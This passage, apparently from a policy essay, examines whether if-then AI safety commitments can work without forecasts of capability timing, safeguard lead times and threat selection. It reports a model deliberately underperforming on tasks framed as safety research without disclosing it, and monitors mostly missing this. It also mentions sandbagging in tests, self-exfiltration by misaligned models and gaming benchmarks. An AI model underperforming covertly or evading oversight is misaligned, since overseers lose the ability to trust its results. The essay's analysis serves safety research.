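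Lourie, Hu and Cho (*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, 2025) reanalyzed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

Newer methods predict accuracy better. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network that learns from the training histories of openly available models. The network predicts how a model's accuracy on a task will develop from its accuracy so far and its loss on individual fragments of text. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. It also worked on families of models that were not in its training data.

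That is accurate enough to be useful, but the method needs scores from early in a training run, so it can warn a developer only after training has started. A buffer also has to cover the largest errors, which an average doesn't show.

*Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) predicts scores from training compute and the amount of text supplied with the question. Its fits held across a thousandfold range of compute, but the experiments used variants of Llama 2, a family of models from 2023.

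Most of these methods work least well for reinforcement learning, where recent progress has been strongest. Developers use it after pretraining to teach models to reason, write code and solve problems. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on this second stage. He was responding to an OpenAI proposal that companies agree on limits based partly on loss.

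oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's figures, lists three successive versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly the same loss. They scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had nearly the same loss, but scored 127 and 149. That is a difference of 22 points, or about 19 months of progress at 14 points a year, and a forecast based on loss alone would have missed it.

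Loss can also change sharply while the index does not. OpenAI has published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Yet METR found no matching change in trend in Epoch AI's index or in its own, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, and that gains in this skill can raise test scores when loss barely changes.

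gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, an online commentary, suggests a simpler cause for the drop in loss. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and the improvements it had accumulated in the meantime arrived together. If so, the jump was real, and OpenAI's staff could have seen it coming when nobody outside could.

### Recent scores against the earlier trend

In the worked model, the developer that pauses at its trigger tests every six months and waits a month for the results, so its buffer must cover seven months of capability growth. How well would a buffer based on the previous year's trend have worked?

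ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in unfamiliar environments. In March, when the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). OpenAI had no trend to work from in March, because a score near zero doesn't show how close a model is to succeeding.

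The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reported that the best agent managed 2.5%. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort. The best score could have risen by at most 2.5 points in the year before the first report, an average of about 1.5 points every seven months. Between the two reports, the rise averaged about 21 points every seven months.

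That rise could still have come from steady improvement, though two results aren't enough to tell. If the odds of success had grown by the same factor every month, the score would have been about 12% at the halfway point and 41% at the end.

At a growth rate of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the buffer is about 8 points. The top public score on 9 April 2026 was 158.6, according to Epoch AI's data. Seven months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), at the top of the range Epoch AI had projected. That was an increase of about 15 points, nearly twice the buffer. Epoch AI revises its scores, so this figure is uncertain by a few points, and progress inside the companies may have been smoother than the release dates suggest.

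METR's time horizon, its measure of task length, has come closest to its earlier trend. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with colleagues at METR, found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. At the 2025 rate, the horizon triples in seven months. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts the latest doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon nearly quadruples in seven months.

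| Measure | Seven-month buffer on the earlier trend | Growth in seven months |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | No trend to use | Under 1% to 70.3% (in eight months) |
| Remote Labor Index | 1.5 points at most | 21 points on average |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 8 points | About 15 points |
| METR's time horizon | Threefold | Nearly fourfold |

None of the buffers would have been large enough. If a developer had allowed for growth to double, its buffer would have been large enough on the last two measures, though only barely on the Epoch index.

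Ajeya Cotra, a good forecaster, did not do much better with the time horizon. In January 2026 she predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Less than two months later, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Faisal's report for November puts recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, at about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. With a month of the year left, that is well above her first guess and well below her second.

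The same proportional increase in task length may not reflect the same gain in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Within the 2-to-30-minute range, a small gain in ability appears as a large increase in task length, so a developer that counts doublings of task length there will overestimate how fast its models are improving.

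### Why a test can understate a model

Barnett and Thiergart's example of GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2024, but better supporting software still makes a large difference to newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models. Someone who had seen only the standard result would have underestimated what the model could do by about 30 points.

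METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a serious attempt to avoid this. Testers first try a model on a small set of tasks, choose the software that gives it tools, and fix failures caused by the setup. They then run it six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. Afterwards they check whether it cheated and whether the limit on its output was too low. The process takes at least one to two weeks and covers only the methods the testers think to try.

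Later training can make a model more capable after it has been tested. This may matter a lot, since scores rose by 10 points across three versions of Claude Sonnet while their pretraining loss hardly changed. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* estimates the upper end of the scores models reach after such training, rather than a typical score, and examines how stable that limit is over time. A developer could allow for later gains by measuring the distance to its threshold from that limit instead of from the model's present score.

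A capable model might also deliberately underperform in tests. METR (2026) warned of this in a February progress report and described the automated monitors it uses to catch it. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) later reported something similar in ordinary work. GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of graded items when OpenAI presented coding tasks as capabilities research, but only about 10% when it presented matched tasks as safety research. The model did not disclose its underperformance, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

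These were research tasks, not tests for a dangerous capability, so they don't show that Astra would hide one. But the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had essentially no such gap, so a developer that had based its margin for error on that model would have left too small a margin for the next one.

The trigger formula allows for all these effects through *m*, the number of points by which a test score may be too low. To choose *m*, a developer has to forecast how much better other people will be at getting results from its model. The developer doesn't have to predict when the threshold will be reached, but it can't work out *m* from past growth in scores.

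### Tests that models have outgrown

A test can put an upper limit on a model's ability only if the model fails part of it. Painter distinguishes between publishing an exploratory set of results and giving a model harder and harder tasks until it starts to fail. Only the second supports a claim that the model is not yet dangerous. Once a model solves nearly everything, its score shows that it has passed a certain level but not by how much.

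METR's task suite reached this point early in 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks that take people more than 8 hours. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

That interval covers more than three and a half doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the recent rate. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when its horizon reaches 40 hours. If the true horizon was 5.3 hours, the developer had more than ten months left, and if it was 66 hours, the model had already passed the threshold. Because of this uncertainty, Ada and Ben could agree about the growth rate and still disagree about whether to stop.

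With so few long tasks, one or two extra successes can also raise a model's horizon considerably. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered most for models at the time. A developer could get those extra successes by training on similar tasks.

METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimates therefore suit a rule about the speed of progress better than one with a fixed threshold, since a factor of 2.3 is more than four months of growth at the recent rate.

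Testers can write harder tasks, as METR did for its November update. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who wrote the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add in its full title that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult, which suggests that the problem remains. Long tasks are slow to prepare because someone has to find out how long people take to do them, and Cotra notes that testers often estimate this instead of measuring it.

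AI cannot yet do all of this work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Because tests therefore take time to build, a developer has to start on the next set before models outgrow the current one. Knowing when to start requires a forecast of how fast capabilities will improve.

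### Whether a broad index is steady enough

Defenders of if-then commitments can answer that a developer shouldn't base its buffer on a single test. Growth on the Remote Labor Index exceeded its buffer by a factor of 14, while growth on the Epoch index exceeded its buffer by a factor of two. Combining many tests evens out the jumps in each. The Epoch index also stayed close to its trend when OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall seven times faster. If a buffer based on that index covers twice the expected growth, the argument goes, Ada and Ben only need to agree that progress won't more than double before the next test.

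This is a good reason to use a broad index to decide how often to test. But each commitment binds one company, and any one company's progress is less steady than the top score. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) separates the index by developer and finds that OpenAI accounted for almost all of the 2024 speed-up. Anthropic's rate of progress did not change then, but it roughly doubled in late 2025.

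A buffer based on past progress would have been too small for OpenAI's jump to o1. OpenAI's best score rose by less than 3 points in the 14 months between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024. It then rose by another 14 points in the seven months to 17 December 2024, when OpenAI released o1. For those seven months, a buffer based on OpenAI's previous year would have been between 1 and 2 points. A buffer based on twice the 6 points a year that Epoch AI gives for the industry's leading non-reasoning models would have been only 7 points.

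Averaging does not protect against a change like this, because reasoning models improved on many tests at once. Such a change may also be hard to recognise afterwards. dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) replotted the scores from METR's assessment of Anthropic and found that they fitted well with a one-off jump from the company's larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. METR interpreted the scores as a 1.9-fold acceleration. The two interpretations lead to different buffers, and outsiders have little evidence for choosing between them because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

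The index may also be a steady measure of the wrong capabilities. Epoch AI cautions that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are hard to check than in mathematics and programming. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths inferred from the index with those that OpenAI and Google measured on their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the inferred lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A trigger based on the index could therefore come much too early for a threshold that depends on real research work.

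A test triggered by a rise in a model's general score could come too late for a narrower danger, since a model can improve at one dangerous task while its general score hardly changes. The developer would then need a buffer for that particular skill, but the previous year's trend has been least reliable for predicting individual skills.

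## Safeguards that take years to build

If a developer won't pause, its buffer has to cover the lead time of its safeguards as well as any jump in capability. The lead time in the worked model was 18 months. Real lead times range from a few months to five years or more, and for some safeguards nobody has a good estimate.

### The classifiers that block weapons requests

Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards are a well-documented example of a short lead time. Anthropic adopted the policy that called for them in September 2023 and first used them in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.

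Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the main defence against misuse, called "Constitutional Classifiers". These are separate language models that check users' requests and the main model's answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful information. To build them, researchers wrote a "constitution" that sorts uses of the model into three groups: prohibited, clearly permissible, and possibly legitimate but relevant to weapons. They generated artificial examples of each and trained the classifiers on them. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

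The researchers had published their method four months earlier in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), after people had spent thousands of hours trying to break it. That version was hard to deploy because it added 23% to computing costs and had a refusal rate of 0.38% on real traffic. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) presented a more robust system that greatly reduced both the added computing costs and the refusal rate.

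Building the classifiers was only part of the work. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its policy, described the rest in a personal account in February 2026. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the company's production systems, keep their running costs low and update them as they improved. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, and decided which customers to exempt. Partners that offered Anthropic's models on their own platforms had to run the same checks. The teams doing this work had different managers and priorities, so the official responsible for the policy met regularly with many departments. Karnofsky was unsure whether the result had been worth so much effort.

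The work took 20 months from the adoption of the policy, or four months from the publication of the research. The shorter figure leaves out the time spent on the research itself, and Anthropic had already run a programme in 2024 that rewarded outsiders for finding jailbreaks.

Tests gave much less warning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was still well below the threshold but had improved somewhat on tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic thought models in the near future might need stronger protection, "given the pace of progress", and decided to have the safeguards ready for its next leading model. Three months later, it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed them. If Anthropic had waited for the February results before starting any research on classifiers, it would probably have had to delay Opus 4 or release it without them.

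### Protecting a model's weights from states

Security against theft can take much longer, depending on who the thief is. RAND (2024), a research organisation, defined five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* after interviewing 32 experts. Each level is named for the strongest attackers a system could probably stop:

- Level 1: amateurs.
- Level 2: professionals looking for easy targets.
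- Level 3: criminal gangs, and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
- Level 4: most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which can carry out more than 100 a year.
- Level 5: most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

The measures build on one another. RAND recommends two independent layers of security at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. In 2024, it judged that developers could take most of the urgent first steps within about a year if they prioritized them. But it called level 5 "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

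*Security*, a May 2025 talk, estimated that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3. The post *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* suggests that level 5 could take five years of research and development. In an essay for the think tank IFP, one of the people behind RAND's levels writes that if US national security depended on such protection tomorrow, the country would still be "years away" from it. The essay proposes that the government coordinate a two-to-three-year national effort and help build secure data centres, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

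A group of engineers and security specialists called the SL5 Task Force has been working since March 2025 to make level 5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on the measures that take longest. It is meant to defend against attackers equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

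To stop them, a developer would keep its weights on isolated machines inside a network with no outside connection. Those machines would run only code that staff had tested and approved, and a physical limit on outgoing data would make copying the weights very slow. Larger amounts of data would have to travel between sites on encrypted disks, which might make it impossible to train one model across several data centres.

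A developer can't add most of these safeguards at short notice. It needs shielded, windowless buildings and chips with security features that take years to develop, so it has to influence chip makers while they are still designing the chips. Even money and time may not be enough. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private companies can vet their staff well enough, or whether anyone can reliably detect malicious content hidden in training data.

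Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought the measures for level 3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Two people who agree that a model needs protection from states could therefore disagree about whether the work would take a year or is impossible.

Even Anthropic's staff disagreed about what ASL-3 security required. Some thought it had to stop skilled employees already authorised to use the weights, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it did not, and Karnofsky believed the company probably met that easier standard even without some of its newer controls.

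### Alignment and legislation

Nobody has a comparable estimate for aligning very capable systems, which means making sure their aims match their developers'. Painter was unsure in 2025 whether anyone could yet show that such a system was aligned.

Alignment methods are also harder to test in advance. Anthropic could test its classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet before it needed them for Claude Opus 4. But a method that aligns today's models may fail on a much more capable one, and developers can't fully check this until they have built that model. They may therefore have to do some of the work after the dangerous model already exists.

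Strong security could help in the meantime, since a model that tried to copy itself out of the company would face many of the same barriers as someone trying to steal it. Thiergart and colleagues note this overlap, but their first draft has no measures designed specifically for misaligned models.

Laws can also take years. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its obligations for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them were due to start in August 2026. The original proposal predated ChatGPT and had no specific rules for such models, so legislators had to add them before the Act passed.

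California was faster. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. But he had introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, which the governor vetoed that September. Counting from the first bill, the process took almost two years. The publication Transformer warned that if lawmakers waited for a model to cross a threshold and then needed "another 24 months", they might be too late.

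A law requiring the hardest safeguards might take even longer. Karnofsky has found that policymakers are much more willing to require practices developers already follow than ones nobody has adopted. If so, companies would have to show that a safeguard works before governments would require it, and the time needed to pass the law would be added to the time needed to develop the safeguard.

| Safeguard | Lead time | How it was estimated |
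|---|---|---|
| Classifiers for biological weapons | 4 to 20 months | From published research, or from adoption of the policy, to first use |
| Urgent first steps to secure weights | About 1 year | RAND's judgement in 2024 |
| Security against the most capable states | About 3 to 5 years | The SL5 Task Force's target dates, and a separate estimate of five years |
| SB 53 | 1 year | From introduction to taking effect |
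| EU AI Act | 3 years and 3 months | From proposal to entry into force |
| Alignment of very capable systems | Unknown | No estimate in years |

### When tests give too little warning

If a safeguard takes longer to build than the warning time that tests provide, the developer can start early based on a forecast, pause until the safeguard is ready, or continue without it. If the safeguard takes five years to build, the trigger in the worked model falls to 122, below the score of the original GPT-4. A developer that did not intend to pause would therefore have had to start building before any model showed much sign of the danger. One that was prepared to pause could have waited for better evidence, but might then have had to stop for up to five years.

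Anthropic faced this choice in early 2026. Its next thresholds concerned more advanced weapons work and the automation of AI research, and staff generally understood that crossing them would require security against theft by states. According to Karnofsky, the company's leadership thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to achieve that security in time. Without it, Anthropic would have to pause development, perhaps for years, or restrict its models so severely that the effect would be similar.

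Preparation suffered as a result. Karnofsky felt that staff could either gamble on ambitious projects that would probably waste resources or improve safeguards gradually and hope that the thresholds were further off. He also felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous capabilities or that the safeguards were on track, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements. Tests can become less trustworthy when safeguards take years to build, because the company has more to lose from finding a dangerous capability.

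Anthropic originally hoped that governments would help by the time it needed its most demanding safeguards. In February 2026, when it narrowed its promise to delay, it acknowledged that government action had been slow and that one company might not be able to build those safeguards alone.

Karnofsky's case against the old requirements depended on a forecast of when Anthropic would reach the thresholds. If Anthropic's leadership had expected to reach them in 2040, the company would have had 14 years to improve its security, and the same requirements might have looked demanding but achievable. So two people who agree about the danger and the safeguards can disagree about whether a company should make the commitment if they expect the capability at different times.

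Several frameworks and plans have included such forecasts from the start. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for stronger security once its models had reached, or were "forecasted to reach", the High level of risk. The hypothetical company in Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment planned for a capability "in N years". RAND recommends finishing one security level before investing in the next, but makes an exception for developers that need several levels within a few years. It advises them to identify the slowest measures and start on them in parallel. To know whether the exception applies, a developer has to estimate when it will need the higher levels.

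As a partial solution, the SL5 Task Force wants developers to do the slow work in advance so that they can switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to. In the worked model, shortening the lead time from five years to six months raises the trigger from 122 to 185, even if the developer never pauses. The developer can then wait for much better evidence before making the final decision.

Developers still have to decide when to begin the slow work. Thiergart and colleagues write that having the option by 2028 or 2029 "requires starting now". To explain why a company might need it, they cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a remark by Anthropic's chief executive that AI might be one or two years from building its own successors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, on the present course, level 5 will probably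 come too late for the thresholds on automated AI research. Someone who expects those capabilities in 2060 might still pay for cheap preparations, but would have little reason to build a secure data centre now.

### Starting early to avoid a delay

Advocates reply that the commitment gives a company a reason to start early. If it cannot release its next model without certain safeguards, it will want to have them ready. Painter argues that executives otherwise tend to see safety and security teams as separate from the company's main work, and that a commitment makes them realise these teams could one day determine how fast the company can release better models.

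The classifiers support this. Karnofsky says researchers prioritized them largely because Anthropic's policy pressed the company to resist jailbreaks. Eight months before Anthropic deployed them, he had written in his Carnegie primer that there was no guarantee anyone would solve jailbreaks within any particular time. The classifiers did not solve them completely, but Anthropic, under this pressure, made more progress than an outsider could safely have predicted.

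The effect on security was more mixed. Anthropic hired more security staff and worked harder to protect its model weights, partly by limiting how much data could leave its systems. Karnofsky worries that this drew attention away from less exciting improvements that would have protected the company against many kinds of attack. The much harder requirements for the next levels did not create the same urgency. He concluded that this kind of pressure works best when the goal is ambitious but achievable, so it is least reliable for the safeguards that take the longest to build.

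The pressure also depends on when a company expects to reach the threshold. Suppose Ada and Ben's company can spend the first $60 million of its safeguards budget now, before anyone knows whether X will arrive. If X arrives, the company would have had to spend the money anyway, and starting early avoids a costly delay. If X does not arrive, the money is wasted.

Ada, who gives X a 60% chance, would start now if the delay would cost more than $40 million, while Ben, who gives it a 3% chance, would start now only if the delay would cost more than $1.94 billion. If the cost is between those figures, they disagree about whether to start now, even though they have accepted the same commitment and fear the same delay.

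### The interval before a capability spreads

Another reply is that dangerous capabilities usually appear first in a few expensive models, which gives everyone else some time to prepare. Helen Toner calls this interval an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. It differs from the buffer in a framework because it begins when people can clearly see that a capability is coming and ends when the capability is widely available.

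Toner observes that the cost of reaching any fixed level of AI capability falls quickly after the first model reaches it. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. Trying to permanently stop such a capability from spreading would require increasingly intrusive controls. Toner would rather use the time before it spreads to make society harder to attack, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and helping power grid operators improve their cybersecurity.

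This would let governments wait until a leading model had shown a capability before preparing for its spread. They would need to forecast only how long other models would take to catch up, not when the first model would have the capability. The best evidence on that is how far open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lag behind the leading closed models. Users can run open-weight models without the developer's classifiers.

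The lag for open models is short. Epoch AI once estimated it at an average of three months on its capabilities index and has put it at four months since January 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity, and the lag may be longer for some other skills. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months when the questions are public, but eight to ten when they are private.

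Even ten months is too short for most of the safeguards in the table. A government that began drafting a law when the first model showed a capability would probably finish after open-weight models had caught up, even if the law passed as quickly as SB 53. A developer could have level 5 security in place in time only if it had already spent years preparing. Anthropic says it can strengthen its classifiers against a newly discovered jailbreak within days or weeks, but those classifiers don't protect anyone from a different company's open-weight model.

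Gathering evidence can also take longer than open-weight models take to catch up with the leading models, as the eight-month Active Site trial did. If governments wait for such evidence, open-weight models may have the capability before anyone has established that the leading models do.

Toner suggests lengthening the interval at both ends. Developers can delay the spread of a capability by keeping their most advanced models private for a while, and researchers can get better at forecasting which dangerous capabilities will appear soon. Her second suggestion reintroduces a date forecast, but only a short-range one. Ada and Ben may agree more easily about the next year than about the next 30 years.

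Good security matters for the first suggestion. If someone steals a leading model and publishes its weights, the interval ends immediately, however far behind other developers are. The time available for safeguards that can be built quickly therefore depends partly on security, which is one of the slowest to build.

Security fixes can also reduce the time defenders have, because attackers can learn from them. Epoch AI reported in October that the model GLM 5.3 had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A plan to repair software before attackers get better models has to account for this.

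Toner accepts that the interval may be too short, especially if AI advances so quickly that several new threats arrive together. She also limits her argument to misuse by people. If the danger is an AI system escaping its developers' control, the first model with the capability could cause the harm itself, before the capability spreads to anyone else.

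## Choosing which threats to cover

A developer can prepare only for threats it has thought of. If a model gains a dangerous ability that nobody listed, no trigger exists for it, and a larger buffer or more frequent testing would not help.

Leaving a threat off the list therefore involves a forecast. The developer expects that models won't gain the ability soon, that it would do little harm, or that other measures will deal with it. Even the first expectation requires only a judgement about a limited period, not a predicted date. Suppose the developer reviews its list once a year, needs a month to test for a new threat and takes 18 months to build the safeguards. Unless it is willing to pause, it can safely omit a threat only if no model will pose it within the next 31 months.

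### Karnofsky's criteria and candidates

In late 2024, companies had published lists of threats but had explained little about how they chose them. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed five criteria for a capability that deserves a commitment:

- There is a plausible account of how it would add to the risks society already faces.
- The safeguards may be hard to build. If they are cheap and quick, developers can simply adopt them.
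- Without safeguards, there is a real chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion.
- The description is precise enough to guide the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice.
- The capability might emerge relatively soon.

The last criterion is a loose date forecast. To apply it, Karnofsky mostly considered abilities that some humans already have, and imagined AI models working through a computer as a remote employee would. This excluded robots and in-person spying. He also left out some threats because he expected another capability on the list to serve as a warning of them.

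The damage criterion requires a forecast of how people would respond. A model might be very useful for fraud, for example, but after the first incidents banks would probably invest in better detection, perhaps using the same AI. Karnofsky thought this could keep the total damage below his limit.

He ended up with six candidates:

- advising a novice on making a chemical or biological weapon;
- helping a state with moderate resources to develop far more damaging weapons of these kinds;
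- making professional persuasion much cheaper, measured for example by the cost of changing one vote;
- raising such a state's cyber operations to the level of the best intelligence services;
- greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws;
- automating AI research or dramatically accelerating it.

Karnofsky based the list on conversations with companies, government institutes and outside experts, and on rough estimates of damage. He thought the case for very high damage was probably weaker for the two cyber threats than for some of the others. The 2017 NotPetya attack cost an estimated $10 billion, but many years had no attack on that scale, and damage seemed to be generally trending downward.

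In his Carnegie primer, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky conceded that today's commitments "might look ill-conceived or irrelevant in the future" and that risks nobody had thought of might matter more.

Two years later, his six candidates look reasonable, but he seems to have underrated the cyber threats. OpenAI paused some of its internal work with Astra in August 2026 because of these threats and, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026), slowed the model's release for the same reason.

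### How the lists have changed

The first frameworks emphasised autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself across the internet and pays for its own computing, perhaps through fraud. The 2023 project on existential risk also chose it as the best question for bringing sceptics and worriers together. But Painter says he gradually became more worried about models automating AI research, a threat he doesn't think the initial policies covered.

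Anthropic made the same change in October 2024. It turned its replication threshold into a "checkpoint" that would prompt more tests and faster preparation, and added a threshold for AI research. Anthropic said it had chosen replication partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It now believed that replication at the level it had first considered did not require ASL-3 safeguards.

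OpenAI and Google DeepMind made opposite decisions about persuasion in 2025. In April, OpenAI stopped specifically testing for it, although its recent models had already reached "medium" risk, as Axios reported in *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Medium was the highest level that OpenAI's first framework allowed for a deployed model, so if OpenAI had kept the category, any further rise could have blocked a release. In September, Google DeepMind (2025) published a new version of its framework, which covers harmful manipulation, according to METR. Of the twelve frameworks METR compared that December, eleven covered biological weapons, but only Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's named persuasion or manipulation.

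OpenAI now lists a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI puts less understood dangers, including autonomous replication, in separate "Research Categories" while it develops tests for them. Requiring a danger to be measurable makes sense for a commitment that depends on tests, but models may become dangerous in ways that nobody can yet measure.

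Anthropic changed its list again in February 2026. According to GovAI, it added sabotage by AI models and removed radiological and nuclear weapons, along with its references to cyber operations. Cyber operations had never been a formal category, only a capability under "active assessment". Anthropic did not explain the removals in its new policy. GovAI suggests the company may have come to think these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

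In its first Risk Report, published the same month, Anthropic said it generally looks for threats that are both likely and potentially very damaging, and where AI clearly adds to the risk. It gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or less damaging, unless it has a specific reason to expect AI to change that. It also favors covering threats that would give little warning, since prevention matters most for those.

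None of Anthropic's later revisions, up to July 2026, added a cyber threshold. In May, Anthropic narrowed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to models that can replace scarce experts. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts this as the main scenario but worries that the company will overlook other routes to such weapons.

| Threat | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
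|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Removed in 2026 | Not tracked since 2025 | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | References removed in 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Persuasion or manipulation | No | Dropped in 2025 | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Added in 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomous replication | Demoted in 2024 | Research category | No separate category |
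| Sabotage or misaligned models | Added in 2026 | Partly, in research categories | Yes |

All three companies cover chemical and biological weapons and automated AI research. They disagree about most other threats, although they build similar models and have access to much the same public evidence.

### The PHP flaws

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that word leaked early and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before they were fixed. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October,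 attackers had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no mass exploitation.

Both companies whose models the researchers used already had cyberattacks on their lists. Karnofsky had written that finding flaws did not clearly pose a major risk by itself, because developers might use the same ability to repair their software first. The danger would come if people found valuable flaws faster than defenders could fix them. Two flaws in one language don't show that this has happened, though the response to them shows how disruptive even two can be.

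An if-then commitment suits this threat only partly. A model that refused to look for software flaws would be less useful to attackers, but it would also have been less useful to the researchers who reported these flaws. Karnofsky suggested assessing how much a model helps each side before releasing it widely. A developer could then give defenders access first, but it would still have to forecast how long they would need to find and fix the most important flaws.

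Anthropic has done something similar for a threat that is not on its list. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent commentary on the company's document, Anthropic kept a powerful model from general release until it had suitable safeguards. It also started Project Glasswing, a joint effort to secure critical software. Claude Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, but its classifiers block a wider range of requests. Mythos 5 remains available only by invitation.

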